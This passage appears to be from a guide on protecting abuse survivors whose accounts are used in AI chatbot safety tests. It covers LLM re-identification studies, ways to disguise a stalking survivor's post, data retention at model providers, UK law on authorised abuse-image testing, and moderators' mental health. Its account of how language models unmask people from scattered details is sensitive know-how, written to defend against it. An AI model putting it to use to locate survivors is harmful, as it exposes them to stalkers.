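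The best available figure for a broad group of working people comes from Wen and Li, who identified 43 out of 1,250, or 3.4%. They mainly used a small, cheap model, so a stronger one would probably identify more.

The ChatGPT conversations are the closest of these materials to what a model tester might hold. After the team masked names, email addresses and file paths, only one of the 30 conversations led to a confirmed identity. Several may have come from the same person, so this doesn't mean that one user in 30 was identifiable. The successful match also combined small clues from several conversations, so such a match is easier when a tester stores a survivor's messages together than when the tester keeps a single short scenario.

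Testers can't rely on AI companies to block these searches. Wen and Li found that an instruction to protect privacy sharply reduced how often most models gave a name, but some models still did. Two freely downloadable models identified people about as well as the best commercial ones, and anyone who runs one can leave the instruction out.

### Why scientists are easier to find than most survivors

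Scientists who describe a project to an interviewer have often already described it, in the same technical language, in a paper that names its authors or in a doctoral thesis, which has only one. Most survivors have never published a description of what happened to them, so a stranger has nothing to match their account against.

Wen and Li's larger experiment supports this explanation. They had a model write interviews based on public details about 822 real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, so they knew whom each interview described. Averaged across the models and settings they tried, the software confidently and correctly named 51% of the professors but only 6% of the actors. A professor's university, subject and publications together usually identify one person. Actors have public careers too, but many people share the same film credits.

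Some survivors have a public record of what happened to them, such as news coverage of a trial, a published court judgment, a memoir or talks they have given. Taking down a web page may not be enough to protect them, because three of the models Wen and Li tested named between 15% and 28% of the 822 people without searching the web.

Survivors who post often are also easier to find. Lermen and colleagues took 9,781 Reddit users who had discussed films in both a large forum and smaller ones, treated each person's posts in the two places as separate accounts, and used software to match them. When set so that 90% of its matches were correct, the software matched 3.1% of the people who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. A searcher can learn much less from an account used for a single post than from one used for two years in a survivors'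 forum, where someone may mention her shifts, her son's asthma and the bus she takes to work. Those details reveal far more about her than her taste in films.

The same tools help a survivor's former partner who knows her name and wants to find her account. Lermen and colleagues list stalkers among the people who might use them. In a related experiment, they searched for the people behind 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News users. With 99% of its guesses correct, the software found 45.1% of the people, compared with 0.1% for an older method. A former partner who would never have found her posts by reading the forum might now find them, and he would recognise what he read.

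### How few details it takes

A stranger can narrow the search quickly even when each detail is ordinary. To estimate how many people fit a description, multiply the population by the share of people who have each trait. Suppose that in a city of 1,000,000, 4% of people are women in their early thirties, 2% work in a school and 1% moved there within the past year. Then the number who fit all three is:

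1,000,000 × 0.04 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 8

If 10% of people have a child under five, adding that detail brings the number down to 0.8, or about one.

This calculation assumes that the traits are independent, meaning that having one doesn't change how likely a person is to have another. Real traits often go together. If women in their early thirties are twice as likely as the average person to work in a school, the first three traits leave 16 people instead of 8. Traits that rarely go together, such as being 34 and being a grandmother, leave fewer people than the calculation suggests.

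With an estimate of "about one" match, the stranger may still have the wrong person. She certainly lives in the city, but other people there may share all four traits. The average number of others who do is 0.8, so the chance that she is the only match is e^(−0.8), or about 45%. A fifth trait held by one person in ten would lower the average to 0.08 and raise that chance to about 92%.

The stranger must also be able to look up the survivor's traits. Many people put their employer and home town on a public profile, but hardly anyone lists a phone contract that a former partner still controls. The former partner doesn't need a profile, and he is choosing among the few women he has treated this way, possibly only one, rather than among a million people.

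### How well rewriting works

Automatic tools for removing names leave most of these traits in place. Wen and Li tested one on 143 of their invented interviews, choosing only those in which at least one model had already identified the person. After the tool masked the names, at least one of the 12 model set-ups they tried still identified the person in 85.3% of the interviews.

Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better, cutting the models' average success rate at identifying people from 75.1% to 34.2%, but only 44 of the 143 people were safe from identification by every model. The researchers' method sometimes changed a detail in one passage but left it unchanged in another. Some models detected these contradictions and treated them as transcription errors.

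False details can also lead a searcher to the wrong person. In some of the original interviews, a model had the right name in its search results but chose someone else, and in 81.6% of those cases it named a specific, unrelated person. A scenario writer who moves a survivor to another town and gives her a new job should therefore check that the new description doesn't fit a real woman there.

*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) describes a more successful method, which uses a model to find the distinctive details in each text that could identify someone, then rewrites only the passages that contain them. The researchers tested it on 53 of Anthropic's interviews that could be linked to a person or a small group. Three models identified between 26 and 40 of them after ordinary name removal, and between 0 and 7 after the new method.

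The team found that its main rewritten versions kept 72% to 76% of the links between a person's background and what that person had said, compared with about 96% for name removal. But the rewritten versions kept at least 96% of what people had said about the subject of the interview, so most of the loss was in the background facts.

Those results are good for a tester worried about strangers, because a test of advice on tracking seldom depends on the woman's career. They are less helpful against a former partner, who recognises the events that this kind of rewriting tries to keep. None of these 2026 studies tested whether someone who had lived through the events could still recognise them.

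### Disguising one account

The survivor's post in the stalking example might have read like this before anyone changed it:

> I'm 32 and work in a primary school. I left my ex last year and moved to Birmingham in January with my daughter, who's three. He's turned up at my swimming pool twice. Last night he texted me "enjoy Marlowe's", which is the café I was sitting in. My phone is still on his account. My friend thinks I'm overreacting. How is he doing this and what should I do?

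The scenario writer first deletes the survivor's age, job and city and the date of her move, because a stranger could look these up. The right answer doesn't depend on any of them, but the country should stay because helplines and laws differ. The daughter could affect the right answer. If the former partner is her father, he might hide a tracker in her bag during a visit, and a good reply might warn about that. This test is about the phone, so the writer removes the daughter and makes sure the scoring criteria don't mention her.

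The next step is to change the events. Bruckman describes how the psychologist Sherry Turkle, for whom she worked as a student, disguised the people in her case studies. Turkle might replace one hardship with another that would have had a similar psychological effect. In Bruckman's invented example, a flood becomes an earthquake, and the person still fears for his life and loses everything he owns. In a model test, the new event has to call for the same advice as the old one. The swimming pool can become a library and a friend's flat. Instead of sending a text about the café, the man can phone while she is in a chemist's and ask what she is buying. He still knows where she is at that moment and wants her to know it.

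Finally, the writer puts the original away and writes the message again in new words. It should keep her self-doubt, because a chatbot that tells her not to worry would be giving a dangerous answer. The result might be:

> My ex keeps appearing where I am, first outside the library and then at my friend's place. Yesterday he rang while I was in the chemist's and asked what I was buying. I'm still on his phone contract. Maybe I'm being paranoid, but how would he know? What do I do?

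Other changes would hide her better but spoil the test by changing the right answer. If the writer replaced the phone contract with a tracking tag hidden in her car, the story would look much the same, but leaving his phone contract wouldn't stop him from tracking her. She would need advice on how to look for the tag safely and keep it as evidence.

If the couple still lived together, the advice would change again, because the man might pick up her phone and read the conversation. If he controlled her money instead of tracking her, almost none of the original criteria would apply. The writer can make any of these changes, but each one creates a new scenario, and someone who knows the subject must write new criteria for it.

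Sometimes the identifying detail is the reason for the test, for example when an abuser has used a device in a way that few people have heard of. Bruckman leaves out sensitive information that she can't disguise, even when this makes the research worse. A tester could also limit who can read the scenario, but that won't help if the abuser is one of the readers.

Before using the new version, the team should search for it as Reagle advises, and should now also have a model with web access search for it. But no search can show whether her former partner would recognise it. The survivor is the best judge of that, because she knows what else he did and which phrases he repeats. If the team has her consent, it can show her the scenario and ask. A team that copied her post without asking can't check with her whether the phone call it invented matches something he really did.

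## How should accounts and scenarios be stored, shared and deleted?

A team should keep as few copies of an account as it can, store the original separately from the scenario based on it, and delete the original once the survivor has approved the scenario. This limits the damage from a leak and makes a survivor's right to withdraw more effective, because the team can only delete copies it knows about.

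Suppose the woman in the stalking example signs the consent form on 1 March 2027 and the scenario first goes to a company on 15 April. By the end of April, most of the copies listed below will exist, all of them derived from her one account. The periods given are suggestions, and local law may require different ones.

| Copy | Who should hold it | For how long | What deletion can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
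| Original account | The scenario writer, in a store that the test system can't reach | Until she approves the scenario, and no later than 15 April | Backups, email attachments, the writer's memory |
| Consent record | Someone who doesn't run the tests, perhaps at a survivors' organisation | As long as the scenario is in use | Copies of the form on phones or in inboxes |
| Scenario | The test team | Until she withdraws or a yearly review drops it | Old versions of the test set, copies on laptops |
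| Prompt sent to a model | The test system | Until the team has checked the run | The copy at the provider |
| Provider's logs | The model provider | The shortest period it will agree to | Flagged messages, legal holds, data already used in training |
| Model's output | The test team, under the same protection as the scenario | Until the team has checked the scores | Quotations in reports and raters' comments |
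| Rater's screen | Nobody, as the tool should not allow downloads | The length of the task | Screenshots, photographs of the screen |
| Published test set, if she agrees to one | Anyone | Indefinitely | Every download, and every model trained on it |

### Inside the team

The original account is the most dangerous copy and the one the team needs least. Researchers often keep raw data for years so that others can check their work, but a later reader can repeat the test with only the scenario that the model received, without knowing which café the man named. The original is useful for checking that the disguise has not changed the right answer, so a second specialist should compare the two versions before the team destroys the original. If a court or a lawyer has already asked for the material, the team needs legal advice before it deletes anything.

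The consent record is harder to deal with because the team needs it to find the woman's scenario if she asks to withdraw, but it also links her name to the story. The team can give the scenario a random code and have someone outside the test team keep the list that matches codes to people. A survivor who fears any such list could instead choose a phrase and quote it if she wants to withdraw. The team would then not need her name, but it could not warn her about a leak, and she could not withdraw if she forgot the phrase.

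*Role-based access* means people can open only what their task requires. The scenario writer reads the original account, red-teamers and raters see the finished scenario, and the person who keeps the consent records has no access to test results. System administrators can often read everything, but they are easy to forget when setting these limits. The system should also record who opened each file. In a team of three, one person will probably have several of these roles, which is a good reason to let a partner organisation keep the consent records.

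Deleting a file rarely removes it from backups. If a team keeps backups for 90 days, it should tell survivors that deletion takes up to 90 days. A faster method is to encrypt each survivor's material with its own key. When a survivor withdraws, the team destroys the key, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including those in backups. This fails if someone has pasted the account into an email, or if the key is also in a backup.

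Outputs need as much care as scenarios because chatbots tend to repeat what people tell them. A sympathetic reply might begin by saying how frightening it must have been when he rang her in the chemist's. If the team deletes the scenario but keeps the reply, it still holds details of the survivor's account. Each output and comment should carry the scenario's code so that one search can find them all.

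### At the model provider

Testing sends out far more copies of an account than most survivors would guess. With most chatbots, each new turn of a conversation sends all the earlier messages again. If a team runs a 12-turn scenario ten times on each of five models from different companies, it sends the first message 12 × 10 × 5 = 600 times. An AI judge that reads each of the 50 finished conversations once brings the total to 650, and the judge may belong to a sixth company.

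What happens to those messages depends on the provider and the type of account. In 2025, OpenAI did not train on data that developers sent through its programming interface unless they opted in, and it normally kept logs for up to 30 days to check for misuse. Google made a similar promise to paying developers, but it could use what people sent through the free version of its Gemini interface to improve its products, and human reviewers might read it. That year, Anthropic began asking users of its consumer chatbot whether it could train on their conversations, which it kept for up to five years if they agreed. A rater who tries a scenario in a personal chatbot account may therefore put it under different terms from those the survivor accepted.

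Providers revise these terms, so before each round of tests a team should read the current version, check it for exceptions and keep a dated copy. For example, Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed it to keep conversations for up to two years if its systems had flagged them as breaking its rules. A red-teamer writing as a stalker is trying to get the kind of reply that such systems flag, so the standard 30-day limit may be least reliable for this work.

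Courts can also override a deletion schedule. In May 2025, a US judge in the *New York Times*'s copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered many users unconnected to the case, and OpenAI had to keep saving new logs until September. The order did not apply to customers with a *zero data retention* agreement, under which the provider doesn't store the messages. A team should ask for such an agreement for sensitive tests and check which features it excludes. If no provider will agree to one, the team can run a downloadable model on its own machines or use only scenarios that describe no real person.

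### Letting other researchers in

The University of Maryland shares its Reddit suicidality dataset only with researchers who apply for it, even though the posts were public on Reddit and the university removed the usernames. The dataset contains posts by thousands of people who wrote on r/SuicideWatch, a forum for people with suicidal thoughts. The university set up the application process with the American Association of Suicidology. Applicants need an ethics board's approval or exemption and must accept conditions on how they use and protect the posts.

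Controlled access mainly means more time and paperwork for researchers, which some can manage more easily than others. A university team already has an ethics board, but a small charity that wants to check a company's claims may not, although it may know more about suicide than the university team. Controlled access can therefore keep out some of the people best placed to find mistakes. A dataset's owner could reduce this problem by offering its own ethics review to applicants who have no board.

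The conditions usually take the form of a *data use agreement*, a contract that names the permitted purpose and the people who may see the data. For survivors' accounts, the agreement should forbid attempts to identify anyone and uploads to outside AI services, and set a date for deletion. The agreement gives a university a strong reason to comply, but it can't retrieve a file that a student has copied to a home computer. The survivor also doesn't sign it, so she may have no right to enforce it.

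A *secure environment* gives more protection. Researchers log in to a computer that holds the data, do their analysis there and take out only results that staff have checked. In the 2021 exercise with donated posts, teams therefore had to bring their software to the data and use the computing power available there. Researchers can still remember or photograph what they read, but they cannot easily copy the whole collection.

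This arrangement is awkward for testing commercial chatbots because they run on their providers' computers, so scenarios have to leave the secure environment to reach them. A downloadable model can run inside it. For other models, the dataset's owner could run the tests itself under a zero data retention agreement with the provider and give outside researchers only the scores. The researchers would have to trust the owner's scoring, unless the owner also let a few of them inspect the conversations in the secure environment.

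### Whether to publish the test

Open test sets let outsiders check results. If a company reports that its chatbot handles 90% of stalking scenarios safely, anyone with the scenarios can repeat the test, find errors in the criteria or notice a missing case, such as one about a shared phone plan. Others can do this with the questions that Prakash and colleagues released. A company that keeps everything private could drop the scenarios its model fails without outsiders knowing.

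Publishing a test also makes it less reliable over time. Developers train models on text from the web, and a model trained on the test's questions and ideal answers may repeat those answers without handling a new case any better. Test builders often put a *canary string*, a unique sequence of characters, in the file so that developers can find the file and remove it from training data. This works only if developers search for the string and everyone who copies the test includes it. A chatbot with web search may also find a published answer during the test.

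Keeping part of the set private, as Scale AI does with half of DistressBench's 718 conversations, makes it possible to look for this problem. Suppose, to simplify, that a model either passes or fails each conversation, and passes 80% of the 359 public ones and 70% of the 359 private ones. The standard error of the difference is:

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 359 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 359) ≈ 0.032

The gap of 10 percentage points is about three times the standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The public half might still be easier, which the team can check by testing whether models trained before publication show the same gap. With only ten conversations in each half, the standard error would be about 19 points, and chance could easily produce the same gap.

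A private test set can also leak while it is in use. Evaluators send it to a provider each time they run the test, and if the terms allow training on those messages, the provider's next model may be trained on the test. The zero data retention agreement used to protect the survivor also guards against this.

Full release suits scenarios that people invented from general knowledge. When a scenario is based on one person's account, full release makes a later withdrawal nearly useless, and removing the scenario can even draw attention to it. Anyone who compares two versions of a public set can see which scenarios are gone and may guess that survivors asked for their removal. A team can hide withdrawals by including them in a larger batch of items that it replaces at fixed dates.

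With *gated release*, people apply for the set and sign an agreement before they get a copy. This keeps out casual readers and most automated collection of training data, and it gives the team a list of people to contact when someone withdraws. But a stalker can apply under a false name or work at an institution that has access, so gating doesn't justify leaving the text about the café in a scenario.

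The third option is to publish reworded scenarios and hold back the originals. Outsiders can then repeat the test, though they can't check whether the rewording made the situation less realistic. Someone could also still identify the survivor if the rewording leaves in recognisable details.

The best arrangement for most teams is probably to publish invented scenarios with all the scoring criteria, and to keep a second set, based on survivors' accounts, for tests they run themselves. This gives up some outside checking of the private set, but anyone could read the criteria, where a mistake would do the most damage.

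### Material that is illegal to hold

Child sexual abuse material is illegal to hold, however securely it is stored. In the UK, making or possessing such images is a crime even if an AI model generated them and no real child appears. Developers who want to know whether an image model can produce them have therefore had to rely on other methods, which the AI Security Institute, a UK government body, describes as indirect and imperfect in *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*. For example, developers can check separately whether a model produces adult nudity and ordinary pictures of children, and if it does both, infer that it might combine them. A safe result on both tests would be reassuring, but it would not show how the model responds to someone determined to get an illegal image.

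Text can be illegal to possess too. A separate UK offence covers possession of any item containing advice or guidance about sexually abusing children. If a red-teamer persuades a chatbot to explain how to groom a child, the saved reply could be such an item. Having a legitimate reason to possess it is a defence, but the person charged has to prove it. A team should get legal advice before it tests for this.

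On 12 November 2025, the UK government announced a way round the problem in *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*. Ministers would authorise AI developers to test what models can produce, along with charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which finds abuse images online and gets them removed. The plan also covered extreme pornography and intimate images made or shared without consent.

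The bill became law on 29 April 2026, according to the law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). Sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), which deal with testing, came into force on 29 June. They let the Home Secretary or another secretary of state make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to a list of offences, including possession of abuse images and of the written guidance described above. Testers can rely on the defence only when those regulations are in force and they are authorised under them.

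The Act contains no rules for storing test outputs or looking after the people who see them. It allows ministers to attach conditions to an authorisation, suspend or withdraw it, charge fees to recover costs, and make it an offence, punishable with a fine, for testers to break the conditions. In the House of Lords, the Home Office minister Lord Hanson promised "rigorous oversight and strict mandatory operational safeguards" (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). The government also said that a group of experts would help design protections for sensitive data, measures against leaks and support for researchers' wellbeing. AISI expects to work on these with the Home Office, and expects only a few organisations to be authorised.

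Parliament may never vote on the detailed conditions, because ministers can put them in individual authorisations instead of in the regulations. Both Houses must approve the regulations, but the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* explains that authorisations need no such approval. The Home Office argues that the conditions will be technical and must change as quickly as AI does. That is reasonable for encryption standards, but it is a weaker argument for a limit on how many hours someone may spend looking at abuse images, which has little to do with the pace of AI. Ministers could put basic wellbeing duties in the regulations and leave the technical settings to each authorisation.

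An earlier version of the clause expressly covered retaining information in connection with a test. Section 111 refers more generally to activities carried out "in the course of, or in connection with" testing. That would probably cover keeping an image long enough to confirm that a safeguard failed, but it might not cover keeping an archive to compare with next year's model. The regulations should settle this by setting a deadline for deletion. For most purposes, a tester needs to keep only the prompt, the model's version and a record that the output was illegal. Even the prompt needs strict protection, because others could use it to produce illegal material.

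The defence also applies only to UK offences. If a tester in London sends the prompt to a model on a server in Virginia, the image may be created in the United States, where a British authorisation has no force. The tester and the provider would need to keep the whole test in the UK or get separate legal cover for each country involved.

The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* welcomes the power to test but objects that testing is permitted rather than required. It calls for developers to be required to show, before release, that nobody can adapt their systems to generate this material. A developer that would rather not know can still choose not to apply for an authorisation. Compulsory testing would close that gap, but more people would look at the results, which makes the lack of rules on their wellbeing more urgent.

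## What does reviewing harmful material do to content moderators?

Many content moderators report serious psychological distress, and doctors have diagnosed severe illness in some. The number made ill by the work is much less certain, because none of the main studies assessed moderators' mental health before they started the job.

Content moderators review users' posts, images and videos to decide whether a platform may show them. Some of the material is harmless, but the pace can be punishing. Gonzalez and Matias cite a platform whose moderators must review 900 videos a day, at 15 seconds each.

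For *The psychological impacts of content moderation on content moderators* (2023), Spence and Bifulco interviewed 11 moderators whose work included child sexual abuse material. The moderators described becoming cynical, anxious and detached, and images came back to them in situations that resembled what they had seen at work. Some avoided children. *Beyond Content Exposure* (Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar accounts from 15 moderators in Africa. A father who had worked on Meta's platforms was afraid of blood and of dying in a road accident, and kept away from his partner and small daughter when he had flashbacks. A woman who had removed footage of women being raped and killed no longer went for walks in the evening. These interviews illustrate the harm that moderators can experience but don't measure how common it is.

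### How many moderators are distressed

Three surveys used the CORE-10, a set of ten questions about the past week that cover anxiety, depression, trauma and risk to oneself, among other things. Scores range from 0 to 40. A score of 15 to 19 is usually classed as moderate distress, 20 to 24 as moderate to severe, and 25 or more as severe.

Spence, Bifulco and colleagues (2024), in *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, recruited moderators through professional networks and social media and asked them to pass the survey on. Nobody knows how many people saw the link, and moderators harmed by the job may have been more willing to answer. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, therefore repeated the survey at a single company in the entertainment industry, where 160 of about 200 moderators took part. Abdelkadir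 and colleagues sent flyers to online groups of African moderators to recruit people who had moderated for Meta, TikTok or a few other platforms.

| | Spence and colleagues | Spence and DeMarco | Abdelkadir and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who answered the distress questions | 188 | 160 | 134 |
| Contact with distressing material | 41% daily | 29% daily | 66% several times a day |
| Distress | 34.6% moderate or worse | 24.4% moderate or worse | 55% moderate to severe, or severe |
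| Score of 13 or more, a level linked to clinical depression | 47.6% | 33.75% | Not reported |
| Low wellbeing | 27.4% | 28.8% | 52%, by a stricter cut-off |

The African survey's 55% excludes people with moderate distress. The other two surveys appear to include them, so the real gap is wider than the difference between the percentages.

Distress was lower in the company survey, which had by far the highest response rate, as one would expect if distressed moderators were more likely to answer the open survey. But the company's moderators were also younger, mostly men and mostly in Asia, and fewer of them saw distressing material every day. Company staff sent them the link, which may have made some of them cautious. The company approved the final manuscript and does not want the data shared.

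This second survey's figures differ between its two versions. The February 2025 preprint of *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* put 33.8% of the same 160 people in the moderate-or-worse range and 46.3% at 13 or more, nearly matching the first survey. The version published in April lowered these figures to 24.4% and 33.75% without explaining the change, though its abstract still reads "over a quarter". The published figures therefore support the first survey less than the preprint's did.

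Papers also disagree about the average CORE-10 score in the general population. Spence and DeMarco cite an average of 4.7 in a sample of 535 adults, less than half the 10.7 they found among moderators. Abdelkadir and colleagues give the general average as 9.9, which would put the same moderators only slightly above it. The lower figure is more plausible, because the clinical range begins at about 11 and an average of 9.9 would put a large share of the public in or near it.

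By either standard, the African moderators were doing badly, with an average score of 21.9. Abdelkadir and colleagues compare this with Spence and DeMarco's 10.7 and conclude that moderators in Africa are worse off than moderators globally. The difference is too large to be chance, but some of it must come from who answered. The "global" figure comes from one company that let researchers in, while the African figure comes from groups of moderators that included union members, most of whom saw distressing material several times a day.

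### What clinical interviews found

The CORE-10 measures general distress and cannot show which condition a person has. In *I've Seen Enough* (2025), Gauthier, Ali and colleagues used separate questionnaires for PTSD, depression, physical symptoms, alcohol and cannabis. Microsoft funded the research but, according to the paper, had no part in its design or analysis.

The researchers studied two groups. They surveyed 166 moderators through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. These moderators spent an average of three hours a day on distressing material, and about two-thirds of them handled images of child abuse. Around Seattle, the team compared 19 moderators with 26 people who labelled ordinary data or worked in technical support. Trained interviewers assessed everyone in the Seattle group and saw them again three months later.

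In the questionnaire results, 25.9% of the moderators abroad and 26.3% of those in Seattle scored above the cut-off for probable PTSD. For probable depression, the figures were 48.5% abroad and 42.1% in Seattle. The paper also reports probable PTSD in 47.8% of the moderators abroad, but that figure counts the same 43 people as a share of the 90 who had reported a qualifying trauma, not of all 166.

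Five of the 19 Seattle moderators passed the questionnaire's cut-off for PTSD, but interviewers found that only one of them had it at the time. Two had met the criteria at some point in their lives.

The results differ partly because the two methods covered different events. The questionnaire covers any trauma in a person's life, and about two-thirds of the comparison workers reported one. The interviewers asked specifically about trauma from moderation. Questionnaires also produce false positives. Gonzalez and Matias stress that screening scales can show who needs a proper assessment but cannot diagnose them.

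A screening questionnaire can flag many more moderators than actually have PTSD. Suppose 50 of 1,000 moderators (5%) have PTSD, and the questionnaire detects 80% of them but also wrongly flags 20% of the others. It would flag 230 people (23%), of whom 40 have PTSD and 190 don't.

One case of PTSD among 19 moderators is consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with any true rate from almost zero to about 26%, so it doesn't prove that PTSD is rare. Nobody has yet interviewed enough moderators to narrow this range.

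### How moderators compared with other workers

The comparison group is the most useful part of the study because it shows how people with similar pay, education and employers score on the same questionnaires. About 15% of this group had probable PTSD and 31% had probable depression, and neither rate differed significantly from the moderators'. Gauthier and colleagues compare the moderators' depression rates with the 2% to 10% of people who have depression in a given year. Those population figures come from diagnostic interviews, which identify fewer people as depressed than questionnaires do, so the comparison group's 31% is a fairer standard.

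In the interviews, the moderators' PTSD symptom severity averaged about 5 out of 80, which is low but much higher than the comparison workers' average. The reported difference was 1.5 standard deviations, which is very large, but the method produced much of it. Interviewers rated symptoms only in people who had been through a qualifying trauma, and only one of the 26 comparison workers interviewed had. That person scored 1, and the other 25 scored zero.

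Three of the 19 moderators had a current mood disorder, and none of the 26 comparison workers did. Gauthier and colleagues describe this as an eightfold difference in risk, but that ratio can't be calculated without a statistical adjustment because the comparison group had no cases. The difference also rests on only three cases. If they were distributed at random among the 45 people, all three would be moderators about 7% of the time. After three months the groups no longer differed.

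Other results were mixed. Among the moderators, 89.5% had at least moderate physical symptoms, such as headaches and stomach problems, compared with 50% of the comparison workers. But 38.5% of the comparison workers drank at a hazardous level, compared with 10.5% of the moderators. Eleven of the 19 moderators had experienced major depression at some time in their lives, compared with 7 of the 26 comparison workers, though some of the moderators' episodes may have come before the job.

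Moderation is not always worse for workers' wellbeing than customer support. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, half of the 89 moderators who had moved from customer support at the same company said that their wellbeing had improved.

### Does the material do the harm, or the working conditions?

If the material itself causes most of the harm to moderators, employers should limit how much of it each person sees. But better management will help more than shorter hours of exposure if most of the harm comes from unrealistic targets, low pay and isolation.

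In all three CORE-10 surveys, moderators who saw distressing material more often reported more distress, which supports the case that the material itself is harmful. In the first, moderators who saw something distressing every day scored 3.4 points higher than those who saw it less than monthly, after adjustment for age, sex, location and time in the job. In the second, the gap was 4.7 points. Among the African moderators, distress scores were 0.9 points higher for each step up a seven-step scale of exposure, from rare to several times a day.

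Spence and DeMarco call this a *dose-response effect*, meaning that more exposure goes with more harm. But their results seem to show a difference mainly between daily exposure and anything less frequent. Moderators exposed daily scored about 4.5 points higher than those exposed weekly or monthly, who scored almost the same as those exposed less often. Neither survey found a link between exposure and general wellbeing, although Abdelkadir and colleagues write that the first did.

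The first survey also supplies the main argument for working conditions. Spence and colleagues added three more facts about each moderator to their analysis:

- Those who talked to colleagues about distressing material scored 3.8 points lower.
- Those who got feedback on how their work helped users scored 3.1 points lower.
- Those who felt bad about taking breaks scored 3.5 points higher.

With these included, the effect of daily exposure shrank from 3.4 points to 1.1 and was no longer statistically significant. The share of the variation in distress that the analysis explained rose from about 9% to 31%.

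Spence and colleagues take this to mean that good colleagues and feedback soften the effect of the material, but they didn't test whether daily exposure is associated with less extra distress among moderators who have support than among those who don't. In their data, daily exposure tended to occur together with less support, less feedback or more guilt about breaks, so the analysis can't easily separate their effects. The estimate of 1.1 is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of −1.4 to 3.6, which includes the original 3.4. Spence and colleagues acknowledge that guilt about breaks may itself be a sign of distress.

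Gauthier and colleagues argue that the amount of exposure is not the main risk. Among the moderators abroad, each extra hour a day of distressing material was associated with only 0.27 more points on a 27-point depression scale, which was not statistically significant. Negative thoughts, stress and avoidant coping, such as drinking or giving up on a problem, were more consistent predictors. Moderators who thought their workplace took wellness seriously were less depressed.

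Some of these predictors overlap with the outcomes they predict. The questionnaire on negative thoughts measures how often people think things like "I'm a loser". Depression causes such thoughts, so a strong link between the two is almost guaranteed. Distress over intrusive memories, another strong predictor, is a symptom of PTSD. These links may help identify which moderators are struggling, but they reveal little about the cause.

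The three-month follow-up is inconclusive. People with more negative thoughts at the start had more depression later, but the analysis did not adjust for how depressed they already were. More than half of those people were comparison workers who did not moderate content. The results on workplace culture are weaker still. Workplace culture was associated with depression in both groups at the first assessment, but not with PTSD in either, and it predicted neither condition three months later.

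### How far the findings can be reconciled

The studies' findings conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they compared different amounts of exposure. Spence and colleagues compared people who saw distressing material daily with people who rarely saw it. Gauthier and colleagues required at least six hours of moderation a week, and their moderators abroad most often reported two hours of distressing material a day, so most of them would belong in the "daily" group of Spence and colleagues' survey. It can be true that daily exposure is worse than rare exposure and also that a third hour makes no clear difference to people who already see such material every day.

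Gauthier and colleagues similarly suggest that employers' limits kept most people at about four hours or less, and that a stronger effect might appear at higher exposure. This explanation fits the moderators abroad, but it fits Seattle less well. The Seattle analysis included comparison workers who saw little or no distressing material, so exposure varied widely, yet hours still made no clear difference. The more likely explanation there is that a sample of about 40 people was too small to show anything but a strong effect.

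Hours are also a crude measure of exposure, because an hour of legal pornography counts the same as an hour of child abuse. The surveys by Spence's team asked how often moderators saw something that an average person might find upsetting, which partly accounts for the content. But a moderator who is already unwell may notice or remember more upsetting items, which would make exposure look more harmful than it is.

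The analyses also held different factors constant. Gauthier and colleagues tested hours while holding constant the number of intrusive memories and the distress they caused. If longer hours lead to more of these memories, and the memories lead to depression, then holding them constant removes part of the effect the researchers were looking for. The same may apply to the first survey, if seeing terrible things every day makes people withdraw from their colleagues.

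Abdelkadir and colleagues have the most detailed evidence on working conditions, but it comes from interviews. Moderators described job adverts for "customer service" or "translation" that did not mention violent material. Some had moved abroad for the job and then found their employer had let their work permits lapse, so they feared the police and could not visit home. Confidentiality agreements kept them from telling their families what they did at work. One said when his queue ran out, he had to keep refreshing an empty screen so that the software would record him as busy.

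The survey found that more frequent exposure to the material was associated with more distress. Problems with permits, pay and pressure from managers could plausibly make people ill too, but the survey's statistical analysis didn't include them, so it can't show whether they matter more than the material.

Frequent exposure probably raises the risk, and working conditions probably affect who suffers and how badly. None of these studies can show which matters more. To find out, researchers would need to follow people who see similar material under different conditions, or different amounts of it under the same conditions.

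### People who have left

A survey of current moderators misses those who left because they could not bear the work. Suppose 100 people start the job and 30 become seriously distressed. If 20 of those 30 resign and everyone else stays, a survey of the remaining 80 would find 10 distressed people, or 12.5%, even though 30% of those who started became distressed. This may be why Spence and colleagues did not find more distress among people who had done the job longer.

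Of these teams, only Abdelkadir and colleagues surveyed former moderators, who made up 83 of their 134 participants. Of those who had worked on Meta's platforms, 78% had moderate-to-severe or severe distress. Among TikTok moderators, the figure was 38% (30 of 78), based on the paper's own counts. The paper gives 47% for TikTok moderators, but that applies only to those who had left TikTok.

The survey can't separate the effect of working for Meta from the effect of having left, so it doesn't show that Meta's moderators had a worse job. All 49 of them had left, while more than half of the TikTok moderators were still working. The researchers did not recruit current Meta moderators because journalists had just revealed the secret site where they worked, and their employer might have been watching for anyone who talked.

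A comparison within TikTok avoids this problem. The 34 former moderators averaged 21.1 on the CORE-10 and the 44 current ones averaged 17.2. The difference is statistically significant, but it could be anything from almost nothing to more than seven points. Former moderators were also more distressed in the wider analysis of all 134 people, which adjusts for platform. But only TikTok had both current and former moderators in the survey, so that result depends on the same 78 people.

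Abdelkadir and colleagues conclude that the job does lasting damage. Several former moderators said they got worse after leaving, when the numbness that had got them through their shifts wore off. But the most distressed moderators may have been the most likely to leave, in which case they were already worse off before they left. Losing the job may also have hurt them, since former moderators who had found other work scored about four points lower than those who hadn't. And people who have recovered may no longer read the groups where the researchers advertised, so the study may have missed them.

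### Whether the questionnaires fit the work

Researchers have rarely tested their questionnaires on content moderators. Gonzalez and Matias reviewed 143 studies that tested measures of burnout, secondary trauma and similar conditions in related jobs, and identified 12 measures that researchers could adapt for people who review harmful content. They found serious gaps in the regions where companies send much of this work.

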